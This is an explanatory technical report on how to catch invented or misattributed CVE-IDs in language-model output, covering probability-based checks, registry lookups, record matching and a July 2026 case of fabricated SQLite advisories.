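The most direct signal is the probability the model gave to the digits it wrote. Suppose a model writes CVE-1900-20417, an ID made up for this example, and handles the sequence number as two tokens, 204 and 17. If it has memorised the ID, it might give 204 a probability of 95% and then 17 a probability of 98%, which multiply to 93%. If it is guessing, the figures might be 3% and 5%, for a product of 0.15%. A program can flag every ID whose combined probability is below some cut-off.

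This method works better on CVE-IDs than on ordinary prose. A model may give a true sentence a low probability because it could have worded the sentence in many other ways, but once it has written "CVE-1900-", only the final digits are left to choose. The program should leave the prefix and year out of the calculation, because they are easy to predict and would make a guess look more certain than it is.

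It should also use the first place where the ID appears. A model that has already written an invented ID will repeat it with high probability, because it is copying from its own text. This is a particular problem for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The model may guess the ID in the reasoning, which the provider may not show, and then give it a high probability when writing the report.

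Further training can also make the probabilities less reliable. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for preferred answers. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and choosing between four options is much easier than producing five digits, so a user would have to measure the effect again for any current model.

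Choosing a cut-off requires collecting IDs from the model and looking up which ones are right, so even this method needs the registry at the start. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 IDs, 50 of them wrong, a cut-off that catches 80% of the wrong IDs but also flags 10% of the correct ones would flag 40 wrong IDs and 95 correct ones. Ten wrong IDs would remain among the 865 that pass, or about one in 86. A lower cut-off would flag fewer correct IDs but let more wrong ones through.

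### Agreement between repeated answers

People who use a model through a service that doesn't reveal token probabilities can ask the same question several times in separate conversations and compare the answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in the autumn.

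If a model spreads its guesses evenly over 1,000 numbers, three answers will agree only once in a million times. Real guesses are less even. If the model gives one wrong number 60% of the time, all three answers will contain that number 22% of the time. Asking more times helps, but a model that has memorised a wrong pair will keep repeating it. The method also requires some randomness in how the model chooses its tokens, since without it the model will tend to repeat even a pure guess.

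A program can easily compare two answers containing CVE-IDs by checking whether the digits match. With prose, it has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Asking a second model instead of repeating the question is a less independent check than it seems, because both models probably learned from many of the same web pages.

In 100 tests, Abdullah and colleagues had ChatGPT write an advisory from a real ID, then give an ID for that advisory. It returned the original ID only once. A checker that required the two IDs to match would therefore have correctly rejected 99 of the advisories, since none came close to the original advisory. The study can't show how often this check would reject a correct advisory, because ChatGPT didn't write any.

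Asking the model repeatedly is also wasteful if the registry is available. Five answers from a large model take more computing than one lookup, and the lookup settles whether the ID exists.

### Asking the model

A user can ask the model how sure it is or whether an ID is real. This method failed completely in 2024, when ChatGPT flagged none of the 100 made-up IDs. Newer models may do much better, but better training can't teach them about records published after their training text ends. At Craci's rate of 281 new records a day, a model whose training text ended six months ago has missed about 50,000. If it calls unfamiliar IDs fake, it will reject genuine new ones, which are often the most urgent.

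Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold in the question. For a threshold of 90%, the instructions would give one point for a correct answer, none for "I don't know" and minus nine for a mistake. A model that is right with probability p can expect p − 9(1 − p) points from answering, which is positive only if p is above 90%. They propose this mainly for the tests that developers use, so that guessing no longer raises a model's expected score. In a single prompt, the threshold can help only if the model can estimate p.

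Models seem to have some sense of what they remember. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), researchers asked three models with web search to write references to scientific papers. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 references, and 48 of those were to popular papers, which it was most likely to have memorised. Even so, only 85.1% of the details in these references were correct, close to the 84.2% that the three models together got right when they searched. GPT-5 was good at choosing which papers it could do from memory, but its choice didn't guarantee a correct reference. Such errors matter more in a CVE-ID, because a single wrong digit makes it useless, while a reference with a wrong page number can still be usable.

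### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a simple statistical classifier that looks for signs of guessing in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of its network produces as it processes text. To build one, a researcher has the model write many CVE-IDs, marks each one right or wrong against the registry, and saves the activations from the moment the model wrote the last digit. The classifier learns from these examples which patterns go with wrong IDs. It can then score a new ID in a fraction of a second without a lookup.

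Kalai and colleagues cite Kadavath and others (2022) as evidence that a model's activations and its answers to direct questions both contain information about whether its statements are correct. A probe of the activations can in principle detect uncertainty that doesn't appear in the model's answers, which would be useful if training has made those answers sound certain.

The wrong IDs in the probe's training set need to be the model's own mistakes. If they are random numbers from a script, like those of Abdullah and colleagues, the probe may only learn to recognise odd-looking numbers. It may also learn that IDs for famous products are usually right, and then accept an invented ID for a famous product. Testing the probe on products and years that aren't in its training set would expose this.

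A probe also requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give to customers, and it has to be rebuilt for each new model. It can't detect errors that the model has learned as facts. If the model memorised CVE-1900-20471 for the Larkspur flaw because an advisory had swapped two digits, its activations should look much as they would if it had memorised the correct CVE-1900-20417.

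## Looking an identifier up in the CVE registry

A program can look up a CVE-ID without access to the model that wrote it. It only has to send the ID to the registry and read the response, though the response is easy to misread.

### From query to answer

A checker can query either CVE Services, where CNAs reserve IDs and publish records, or the NVD, which keeps its own copy of the records. According to the CVE Program, CVE Services has a REST interface, so a program can request a web address and receive structured data instead of a web page. The NVD has a similar interface.

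With CVE Services, a lookup goes like this:

1. Extract the ID from the text and test it against the strict pattern. If it fails, stop.
2. Request the record for that ID. CVE Services returns either the record or the error code 404, the web's usual code for "not found".
3. If there is no record, ask for the state of the ID itself. Anyone can do this without an account, and the response distinguishes a reserved number from one that no CNA holds.
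4. If there is a record, read its state, because rejected IDs can have records too.
5. Keep the record so that its contents can be compared with the text.

To look up an ID in the NVD, the program sends it in a parameter called cveId. NIST's *Getting Started*, a guide for programmers, warns that a request for a record that isn't published yet may return the success code 200 with an empty list of results. A program that checks only the code could then accept an invented ID, so it should read the field totalResults, which gives the number of matching records.

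CVE-2025-70873, a flaw in SQLite, shows what a successful lookup returns. GCVE's *CVE-2025-70873* (2026) shows the CVE record together with the NVD's version:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| State | Published |
| CNA | MITRE |
| Date reserved | 9 January 2026 |
| Date published | 12 March 2026 |
| Vendor, product and version | "n/a" in all three |
| Description | An attacker can read memory through a crafted ZIP file; SQLite 3.51.1 and earlier |
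| NVD status | Awaiting Analysis |

The existence check passes, but the product field contains "n/a" and the product name appears only in the description. A program that compared only the product field with a report about SQLite might flag a correct citation.

The NVD status describes only NIST's own work on the record. NIST's *Vulnerability Status* lists six statuses for published records. One of them, labeled "Not Scheduled" on the website but "Deferred" in the data that programs receive, means that NIST has no current plan to add a severity score or product names.

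### Published, reserved, rejected and absent

| Result | What the registry holds | What it means for a cited ID |
|---|---|---|
| Published | A record with a description and references | The ID exists, and a checker can compare the record with the text |
| Reserved | A number that a CNA has set aside, without details | It may be an early citation of a real flaw or a lucky guess |
| Rejected | Usually a notice that gives the reason | Nobody should use the ID any longer |
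| Absent | Nothing | The ID is probably invented or miscopied, if the query worked |

A CNA may reject an ID because it duplicates another, the requester withdrew it, or the CNA assigned it by mistake. The rejected record stays on the list so that people who come across the ID can see that it is invalid. A report that cites a rejected ID may have been correct when it was written.

Rejecting a published CVE removes the data that the CNA and others had supplied, according to ManKier's *cve-reject*, the manual page for a tool that CNAs use. A checker then has no description to compare with the report unless it kept an older copy. A CNA can also reject a reserved ID without creating a record, so some rejected IDs have no notice explaining what happened.

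A rejected ID can return to the published state if it has a record, or to the reserved state if it has none. An absent ID can become reserved at any time. A checker that stores its results should therefore also store the date of each lookup.

The NVD includes rejected records in its responses by default. A program can leave them out with the parameter noRejected, according to the interface's reference manual, NIST's *Vulnerabilities*. This is a poor choice for a checker, because rejected IDs would then look the same as absent ones.

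### When a genuine ID is missing

CVE-2025-70873 spent 62 days in the reserved state. The NVD leaves out reserved IDs, so a search there during that time would have found nothing, just as it would for an invented ID.

Attackers can exploit a vulnerability before its CVE record is published. Plugin Vulnerabilities' *CVE Rule Allows MITRE to Hide When They Are Failing* (2025) describes a case from 28 February 2025, when a service that tracks attacks reported attempts to exploit CVE-2024-48248 while the public entry showed only that a CNA had reserved the ID. A checker that deleted every ID without a published record would have removed this one from a warning about a real attack.

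Further delays follow publication. New records reach the public list hourly according to the CVE Program's *CVE Services* page, but about every seven minutes according to its guide to the download repository. The NVD then takes a little longer. In the SQLite case, the NVD's copy has a time stamp of 19:16, about half an hour after the CNA's part of the record, at 18:44.

Occasionally the NVD falls much further behind. On 8 May 2024 the CVE Program introduced a new version of its record format, and according to NIST's *National Vulnerability Database* page, the NVD couldn't process records in that format until 14 May. For six days a correct new ID could be on the CVE list but missing from the NVD. In July NIST reported availability problems with the NVD's interface, and in August it warned of possible interruptions during a week of server maintenance.

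A checker can also flag genuine IDs if a report cites many of them and the checker records denied requests as "not found". The NVD allows five requests in any 30 seconds, or 50 for users who register for a key, and may deny requests above the limit. NIST recommends pausing for six seconds between requests, so checking a report with 40 IDs takes about four minutes.

The CVE Program also runs a test system for CNAs, with its own IDs and fake records. If a developer leaves a checker connected to it, the checker will accept some IDs that aren't in the real registry and reject some that are.

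A program should report "could not check" after a timeout or a denied request, and "reserved" for a reserved number. It should call an ID absent only if CVE Services has responded properly and no CNA holds the number. Even then, it should not call the ID invented, because a person or a model may have miscopied a digit.

### The CVE list and the NVD in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts published records in the CVE Program's own repository:

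| Period | Records published |
|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 47,801 |
| January 2026 | 4,275 |
| April 2026 | 5,649 |
| June 2026 | 7,815 |
| August 2026 | 12,252 |
| October 2026 | 17,001 |
| November 2026 | 17,223 |
| January to November 2026 | 106,057 |

Other counts differ in detail, but nobody disputes the trend. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's threat researchers counted 10,740 disclosures for August. Cornelißen quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, who attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI.

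New CVEs have exceeded forecasts. Greig mentions expert projections, reported in late September, of 96,000 for the whole year, but by Epoch AI's count the total passed that in mid-November. The monthly count may be levelling off. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) links to a report that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, sees signs of a peak, and November's count was only slightly above October's. But CNAs had published 3,291 records in December by the 5th, a faster daily rate than November's.

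The growth in sequence numbers breaks range checks based on the previous year's numbers. Suppose a developer decided in January 2026 to reject any sequence number above 80,000, since the 2025 numbers had gone only a little past 71,000. That check would have rejected CVE-2026-123890, in VMware vCenter, and CVE-2026-129448, in Apache Roller, both of which CISA added on 20 November to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are exploiting (Trent, 2026, *Security Check-in Quick Hits*).

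NIST analysed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. It then gave up analysing every record, and in April 2026 it moved all unanalysed records from before March into the "Not Scheduled" category. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that month, "Our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

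In August NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for AI-powered vulnerability research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). CISA followed in September with a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical, partly because the plan didn't deal with software identifiers, the standard names that would let a program match a record to a product reliably.

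The CVE Program's legal basis is unsettled. Its contract with MITRE nearly lapsed in April 2025, and an amendment planned for the 2027 defence bill would write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials have warned Congress against rules so rigid that the programme couldn't adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). Anyone who builds a checker on a single registry service risks losing that service, since its funding has already nearly run out once.

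Dates in the records are less reliable than the IDs. In November, MITRE acknowledged that 87% of its own recent records had inaccurate publication times, and it plans to retire the system responsible in 2027 (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). The SQLite record, which MITRE published, gives its publication time as exactly midnight, more than 18 hours before the time stamp on MITRE's own part of the record. A checker shouldn't reject a citation because its date differs slightly from the registry's.

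### Live queries and local copies

A program can download the whole list and search it locally instead of sending a query for every ID. NIST's *API Workflows* recommends this for users who need speed or constant availability, might exceed the request limits, or serve large organisations. NIST's documentation gave the NVD's size as 329,782 records early in 2026. Adding the records published since then gives about 430,000 at the end of November. The NVD returns at most 2,000 records per request, so a full download takes about 215 requests, or a little over 20 minutes with the recommended pauses. After that, the program can update its copy by requesting only the records that have changed, at most once every two hours.

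The CVE Program's repository is a better source than the NVD for an existence check because the NVD gets its records from the CVE list. A developer can copy the repository with Git and update the copy at any time. The program also publishes a full archive every midnight and an hourly file of everything that has changed since then. OSV.dev, a database of flaws in open-source software, now reads the CVE list directly and gets new records to its users much faster as a result, according to its *Faster, Cleaner CVE Data*.

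Old download scripts need checking because the CVE Program stopped supporting its earlier formats, such as CSV and XML, on 30 June 2024. A tool that still uses a file in one of those formats is missing more than 170,000 later records, according to Epoch AI's monthly counts.

How quickly a copy goes out of date depends on the rate of publication:

| Age of the copy | Records missing at the 2025 average | Records missing at the November 2026 rate |
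|---|---|---|
| One hour | 5 | 24 |
| One day | 130 | 570 |
| One week | 920 | 4,000 |
| 30 days | 3,900 | 17,000 |

A copy of the CVE list made at the end of 2025 would now lack about a quarter of the records, including every flaw first published in 2026. The missing records matter disproportionately because security reports tend to be about new flaws. The copy would also still contain IDs that CNAs have since rejected.

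| | Live query to CVE Services | Local copy |
|---|---|---|
| New records | Available on publication | Missing until the next update |
| Reserved IDs | Distinguished from absent ones | Look the same as absent ones |
| Speed | One network request per ID | Practically instant |
| If the network fails | No answer | Still works, but ages |
| Privacy | The registry's operator can see which IDs someone checks | Nobody outside sees |

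A program can search a local copy of the registry first and send a live query only for IDs it doesn't find there. It then won't flag a valid ID whose record is newer than the copy, but it can still accept an ID that was rejected after the copy was made.

### Fitting the list into half a megabyte

A program that runs inside a web browser or on a small device may not have room for full CVE records. If it only has to check whether an identifier exists, it can use a Bloom filter, a compact way to test whether something belongs to a set.

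The filter is a long row of bits, all initially 0. To add a CVE-ID, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which picks one position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test an ID, the program calculates its positions the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the ID is not in the set. If all are 1, the ID is probably in the set, but other IDs may have set the same bits.

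For n IDs and a false acceptance rate p, the best possible filter needs

m = −n ln p / (ln 2)²

bits. At p = 1% this is about 9.6 bits per ID, with seven hash functions. A list of 400,000 IDs, roughly the total at the end of September 2026, needs 0.48 MB. The 430,000 of late November need about 0.52 MB.

The filter has to grow with the list. A filter built for 430,000 IDs would hold about 637,000 after a year of additions at November's rate, and it would falsely accept about 5.5% of absent IDs instead of 1%. An ordinary Bloom filter also doesn't support deletion, so removing rejected IDs means building a new filter.

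CVE-IDs allow an even simpler solution because their sequence numbers mostly start near 1 and run upwards. A program can keep one bit for each number in a year's ordinary range and set it to 1 if the registry has a published record. If half of those numbers have records, this takes two bits per record, or about 0.11 MB for 430,000 records, and makes no false acceptances. The few IDs with much higher numbers can go in a separate list.

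Either version works offline, but both rely entirely on registry data to catch a wrong ID, and somebody has to keep that data up to date.

### Namespace density

The simple row of bits is so small because CVE-IDs fill much of the available range. This also makes an existence check weak. The namespace density, d, is the share of plausible IDs that the registry lists, so a random plausible guess passes the check with probability d.

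A rough estimate for a given year divides the number of published records by the highest ordinary sequence number. The record counts below come from Epoch AI and the highest numbers from GCVE and Trent:

| Year | Records published | Highest number seen | Estimated d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 28,312 | 54,149 | 0.52 |
| 2025 | 47,801 | 71,086 | 0.67 |
| 2026, to 21 November | about 101,000 | 129,448 | 0.78 |

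These figures are approximations because the counts go by publication date, not the year in the ID. The figure for 2026 is probably too high because it includes records such as the SQLite flaw, whose ID begins with CVE-2025. Any figure whose "highest number seen" is below the true maximum is probably too high as well. The figure for 2023 is probably too low. The highest numbers from that year appear in a notice about the Linux kernel, whose developers became a CNA only in February 2024, so many of those records must have come later. Anyone with a local copy can get an exact figure by counting the published records with each year's prefix.

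Density is below 1 partly because CNAs reserve more numbers than they have published. The CVE Editorial Board's *CVE ID Syntax status update* (2013) explained that the numbering had reached CVE-2013-1617 by 5 February because CNAs had reserved large pools for the year ahead. Some people had taken the number to mean more than 1,600 disclosures in five weeks. CNAs can still reserve any quantity of numbers, in sequence or not. A checker that accepted reserved numbers would therefore pass an even larger share of guesses.

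Suppose a share f of the IDs that a model cites are random inventions, and all the others are correct and in the registry. Out of N cited IDs, fdN inventions pass the existence check, as do all (1 − f)N correct ones. The share of inventions among those that pass is therefore

fd / (fd + 1 − f)

With f = 0.1 and d = 0.7, 100 of every 1,000 cited IDs are invented. The check catches 30 of these and passes the other 70, along with the 900 correct IDs. This reduces the error rate from 10% to 7.2% (70 of 970), a small improvement for a check that many people would regard as verification.

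| Share invented, f | d = 0.5 | d = 0.7 | d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 7.2% | 8.2% |
| 50% | 33% | 41% | 44% |

The 1% false acceptance rate of a Bloom filter hardly matters here. It would accept at most about one more of the 100 invented CVE-IDs, while 70 would pass anyway because the registry is so densely filled.

The formula assumes that the registry contains every correct ID. If 1% of the 900 correct IDs are still unpublished, nine of them fail along with the 30 invented IDs. Almost a quarter of the failures would then be correct IDs, so even a failed check needs some follow-up.

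### Models don't guess at random

A model's invented CVE-IDs aren't evenly spread over the available numbers, so d is only a starting point. For a real model, the formula uses a instead of d, where a is the share of those IDs that pass the lookup.

If a model fills a gap by reproducing another flaw's ID from its training data, that ID almost always exists. Suppose half of a model's invented IDs are of this kind and the other half are random guesses. If 70% of random guesses exist in the registry (d = 0.7), the share of invented IDs that pass the lookup is a = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If 10% of all the IDs the model writes are invented (f = 0.1), invented IDs make up 8.6% of those that pass.

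The range of numbers a model guesses from also affects whether a guess passes the lookup. Text written before 2026 contains few six-digit sequence numbers, so a model trained on it will probably guess a five-digit number for a 2026 flaw. That guess would probably fail in January, when CNAs have published few records for the new year, but it has a good chance of passing late in the year, after CNAs have had months to publish records for five-digit numbers.

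The one direct measurement is much lower than the estimates of d. Abdullah and colleagues had ChatGPT make up vulnerabilities and supply IDs for them, and 10 of the 100 IDs were in the database. With a = 0.1 and f = 0.1, invented IDs would make up 1.1% of those that pass the existence check. ChatGPT may have chosen numbers from parts of the range that CNAs had hardly used, and the registry has grown a lot since the 2024 test.

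An organisation that wants a figure for its own model can collect a few hundred of the model's wrong IDs and count how many the registry lists. It should repeat the count whenever the model changes, and at least every few months, because an invented ID that is unassigned at the first count may be assigned to a real flaw within months.

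## What a registry match does not prove

If the registry lists 70% of plausible numbers, 70 of every 100 randomly invented CVE-IDs pass an existence check. Each of those 70 belongs to some other flaw, so comparing the registry's record with the text should expose most of them. The comparison doesn't help if the record itself describes a flaw that doesn't exist. It can also fail in registries where anyone can choose a name, because an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and write a record to fit it.

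### Comparing the record with the text

In the Larkspur example, the model reports that an outsider can run commands on a mail server but cites CVE-1900-31188, which belongs to a photo-gallery plug-in. The correct ID is CVE-1900-20417. With some more invented details, a program might have this to compare:

| Field | Model's report | CVE-1900-31188 | CVE-1900-20417 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Larkspur | Brightframe | Larkspur Software Ltd |
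| Product | Larkspur | Brightframe Gallery | Larkspur Mail Server |
| Version | 4.2 | Before 2.0 | 4.0 to 4.3 |
| Flaw type | Outsider can run commands | Script injection in web pages | Command injection |

A program that requires identical text rejects both records, including the correct one, because "Larkspur" and "Larkspur Software Ltd" are different strings. The program first has to standardize the names, for instance by dropping endings such as "Ltd" and looking up known aliases. It also has to compare each part of a version as a number, since 4.2 lies between 4.0 and 4.3, and 4.10 comes after 4.9. Flaw types are harder to match because the descriptions can refer to different things. Here, "command injection" is the cause and "outsider can run commands" is the effect, so the program needs a list of which causes lead to which effects.

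If the fields are empty or disagree, the program can measure how similar two pieces of text are. A common measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into the other. One way to convert it into a score is

similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer string

"Heap overflow in Larkspur 4.2" and "Heap overflow in Larkspur 4.3" differ in one of 29 characters, so their similarity score is 97%, although they concern different versions. "Outsider can run commands" and "remote code execution" can describe the same flaw but share hardly any wording. The measure works better on titles, which people copy, than on descriptions, which they rewrite.

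A language model can judge whether two differently worded descriptions concern the same flaw. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a program for checking scientific references that uses a second model only for suspicious cases, where an identifier leads to a real paper but the title differs from the one cited. The second model receives the citation, the real paper's details, the similarity score, and the first model's verdict and reasoning. It can overrule the first model, but the program keeps the original verdict so a person can review both.

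Models make systematic mistakes as judges. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, a person reviewed a model's verdicts on 521 reference details. The model had treated the preprint and the published version of one article as different papers because their DOIs began differently. A model comparing CVE records could make a similar mistake about a product that has changed hands, since the record may still name the old vendor.

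### Identifiers that belong to something else

Record matching has been tested most thoroughly on scientific references, because public databases hold a title and a list of authors for most DOIs. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders and looked up all 176 references. The model had invented 35 of them and supplied a DOI for 33 of those. Of these DOIs, 12 led nowhere and 21 (64%) led to unrelated articles, so an existence check would have passed those 21. With only 33 cases, the true share could easily be anywhere between 47% and 78%.

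A test of GPT-4's medical references gave a similar figure. *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems* reports 76 correct DOIs, 83 incorrect ones and 42 that didn't exist. If all 83 incorrect DOIs belonged to other works, 66% of the 125 faulty DOIs would have passed an existence check.

Both models are now old, but a newer one made the same kind of error in the 2026 BibTeX study. When asked for a reference to a little-cited medical paper, GPT-5 gave the details of a different paper, including its DOI.

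Models also attach wrong identifiers to real sources. In the study by Linardon and colleagues, 38% of the DOIs given for real works were wrong. The equivalent in a security report would be a real flaw listed under another flaw's CVE-ID. An administrator who saw the mismatch should search for the correct ID rather than dismiss the warning.

### How often matching goes wrong

A matcher's precision is the share of its warnings that are right, and its recall is the share of wrong identifiers that it catches.

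In May 2026 *The Lancet* published an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. For each reference, a program fetched the record for the cited identifier from PubMed and the DOI registration agency Crossref, and compared it with the details in the citing paper. After applying several filters to remove false alarms, the program searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the remaining mismatched references. It classed a reference as fabricated if no database held the work, and as an ordinary error if the work existed under another identifier.

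Of 97.1 million references, the program classed 4,046 as fabricated, with a precision of 91%, so about 360 were probably false alarms, or one for every 270,000 references checked. The filters had to be this strict because fabricated references were rare, at about one in 24,000. A program that wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 1,000 would have raised about 97,000 false alarms.

Strict filters may also discard references that really are fabricated. Practical Neurology notes that the audit estimated precision but not recall, so the number of fabrications it missed is unknown. The audit also covered only references with a PubMed number. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that this limit excluded 23% of references.

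Commercial tools have similar trouble. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, describes a joint analysis with Grounded AI, which sells a reference checker. The company's program ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by risk, and *Nature*'s reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 contained at least one invalid reference, 22 had suspect references that were genuine, and 13 remained unclear. Some false alarms occurred because the program couldn't always read journals' differing citation styles.

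Errors in an audit can also make real citations look fabricated. In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no source. İlter withdrew the figure that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), after a reader's question prompted a second look. The program had read the references from PDF files, where spaces between words often disappear, so it had copied DOIs together with the text that followed them. When lookups of these garbled DOIs failed, it reported them as invented. Of the 939 citations it had flagged, İlter could trace 731 to the papers' own source files, and none of those was fabricated.

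The second audit read the source files directly and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012. Its automatic first pass marked 49 references as candidates, but only five were fabricated. It classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. İlter found these eight by going through 326 doubtful references one by one with help from Claude, but nobody else checked the verdicts independently.

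| Audit | What the program flagged | Confirmed | Known to be missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | 4,046 references | About 91%, by estimate | Not measured |
| Naddaf and Quill | 100 papers | 65, with 13 unclear | Not measured |
| İlter, January 2026 | 939 citations | None | All 13 fabrications |
| İlter, November 2026, first pass | 49 references | 5 | 8 of 13 fabrications |

Two of the fabricated references that İlter found had the correct identifier of a real paper but an altered title and invented authors. Looking up the identifier would have made them seem more credible. A security report can have the same problem if a model cites the right CVE-ID but names the wrong version as the fix, which leaves an administrator who follows the advice exposed. A checker therefore has to compare each claim with the record separately, even if the product matches.

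Researchers who only want the overall rate of hallucinated references can correct for real references that a matcher fails to find. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) measures how many references failed to match before language models came into use, and counts only the excess since then as hallucinated. This correction doesn't work for a single CVE-ID, because it doesn't identify which of the unmatched references a model invented.

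None of these rates carries over directly to CVE-IDs, but an example shows what a moderately good matcher could achieve. Suppose it catches 90% of misattributed IDs and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If 900 correct and 70 misattributed IDs have passed the existence check, it flags 45 of the correct IDs and 63 of the misattributed ones. Of the 862 IDs that remain, 7 are misattributed, so the error rate falls from 7.2% to 0.8%. But about two in five of the 108 warnings are false, and someone has to check them all.

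The assumed 90% may be too high if a model tends to confuse flaws in the same product. The vendor and product then match, and only the version and description can reveal the error.

### Payee names and bank accounts

The modulo 97 check catches typing errors in an IBAN, but a valid IBAN can belong to anyone. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer a check of the payee's name against the account at no extra cost, according to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025). This duty comes from Article 5c of the EU's Instant Payments Regulation. Siebrecht explains that it covers both standard and instant transfers, and that firms outside the euro area have until 9 July 2027 to comply.

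Kirchmann's *Verification of Payee* describes how the payer's bank passes the name and IBAN that the payer enters to the payee's bank. The payee's bank replies with "match", "close match", "no match" or "verification not possible". For a close match, the payer also sees the name on the account and can judge whether the difference matters. "Verification not possible" keeps a technical failure from being mistaken for a wrong name.

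Names cause the same trouble here as in CVE records. The Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025) lists name matching and data quality among the industry's main challenges. Finance Finland's *Online credit transfers will change on 9 October* warns that customers may know a business by its marketing name, while the bank has its registered name. It advises payers who get an unexplained mismatch to ask the business, not the bank.

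A CVE record can match a report in every detail even though the flaw it describes doesn't exist. Similarly, a bank's payee check can show that an account belongs to the named payee, but not that the payee's invoice is legitimate.

### The SQLite records of July 2026

In late July 2026 a new GitHub account published 55 security advisories within a few days. Many concerned SQLite, and others covered libraw, an image library, and an audio decoder. MITRE assigned CVE-IDs and began publishing records that linked to the advisories. Many records described a "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed.

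The Linux distribution Fedora includes SQLite, so a member of Red Hat's security team opened a bug report about one of the records on 28 July (Nair, 2026, *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite*). Less than five hours later Petr Khartskhaev, who was responsible for the package, closed the report and called the record "completely bogus". The version named in the record didn't contain the code in question. In later versions that did, the function ended immediately after freeing the memory, so nothing could use it again. The advisory's proof of concept had no effect either.

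The next day SQLite's creator warned users on the project's forum that there were dozens of these records and that a random sample had not turned up a valid one (Hipp, 2026, *Fake CVEs against SQLite*). The Linux company SUSE had run many of them through Claude, which also classified them as fabricated.

On 30 July, JFrog published its tests of six records. Its researchers compared each advisory with the source code of the versions it listed, compiled SQLite from the official releases and ran each proof of concept with a tool that detects memory errors. The severity scores are out of 10.

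| CVE-ID | Score | What contradicted the advisory |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | 9.8 | SQLite 3.41 didn't contain the function, which its developers added in 2025 |
| CVE-2026-51303 | 9.8 | The supposed fix made no changes to the file in question |
| CVE-2026-51300 | 9.1 | One of the two cited lines was a comment, and the other allocated memory |
| CVE-2026-51297 | 8.8 | SQLite 3.41.0 didn't contain the function |
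| CVE-2026-51296 | 7.5 | The advisory cited line 3,555 of a file with 2,706 lines |
| CVE-2026-51304 | 7.5 | The function had the wrong arguments, and SQLite cleared the pointer at once |

None of the six proofs of concept caused a crash. Three ran as ordinary database queries, and SQLite rejected the other three as malformed before they could reach the code they were meant to attack.

JFrog judged 54 of the 55 advisories to be complete fabrications and the other to describe a real bug with unverified details. It presented evidence for only six, so accepting the full count means partly trusting JFrog, but Khartskhaev and Hipp had reached the same conclusion about the records they examined. JFrog also ran the advisories through GPTZero, a detector of machine-written text, which classified them as AI-generated. This is much weaker evidence of fabrication than the missing functions, because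 a model can also write up a real flaw.

On 31 July MITRE appeared to have rejected the whole batch, according to Coopersmith's message to an open-source security mailing list, *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026). MITRE had apparently kept publishing the records until the day before. Wiz's *CVE-2026-51294* dates one of them to 30 July, a day after Hipp's warning, but Gooding reported that MITRE's publication times are often inaccurate.

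While the records stood, a report that cited one accurately would have passed every comparison with the registry. Other databases seemed to confirm the flaws but had taken their information from the same records. The NVD listed severe scores, and Red Hat at first gave CVE-2026-51302 the maximum score of 10. According to Wiz, Germany's and the Netherlands' national cybersecurity agencies later withdrew advisories based on the fabricated records. A checker that counted these scores and advisories as separate confirmations would have become more confident in a flaw that didn't exist.

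JFrog suggests some warning signs that readers can check without running any code. The flaw may be missing from the software maker's own security page, or the record may not link to a change in the source code. JFrog also lists empty product fields, but these are a poor warning sign in MITRE's records. In the forum thread that Hipp started, a user called nyan complained that MITRE often enters "n/a" in these fields, and the SQLite record from March, CVE-2025-70873, has the same gaps.

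The SQLite fakes were discovered quickly because the software is famous and its code is public. A false record about a little-used, closed-source product could go undetected for much longer. Afek Berger of JFrog said in The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* that a convincing fake now takes almost no effort to produce, while checking one takes as much work as ever.

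### What a CVE-ID certifies

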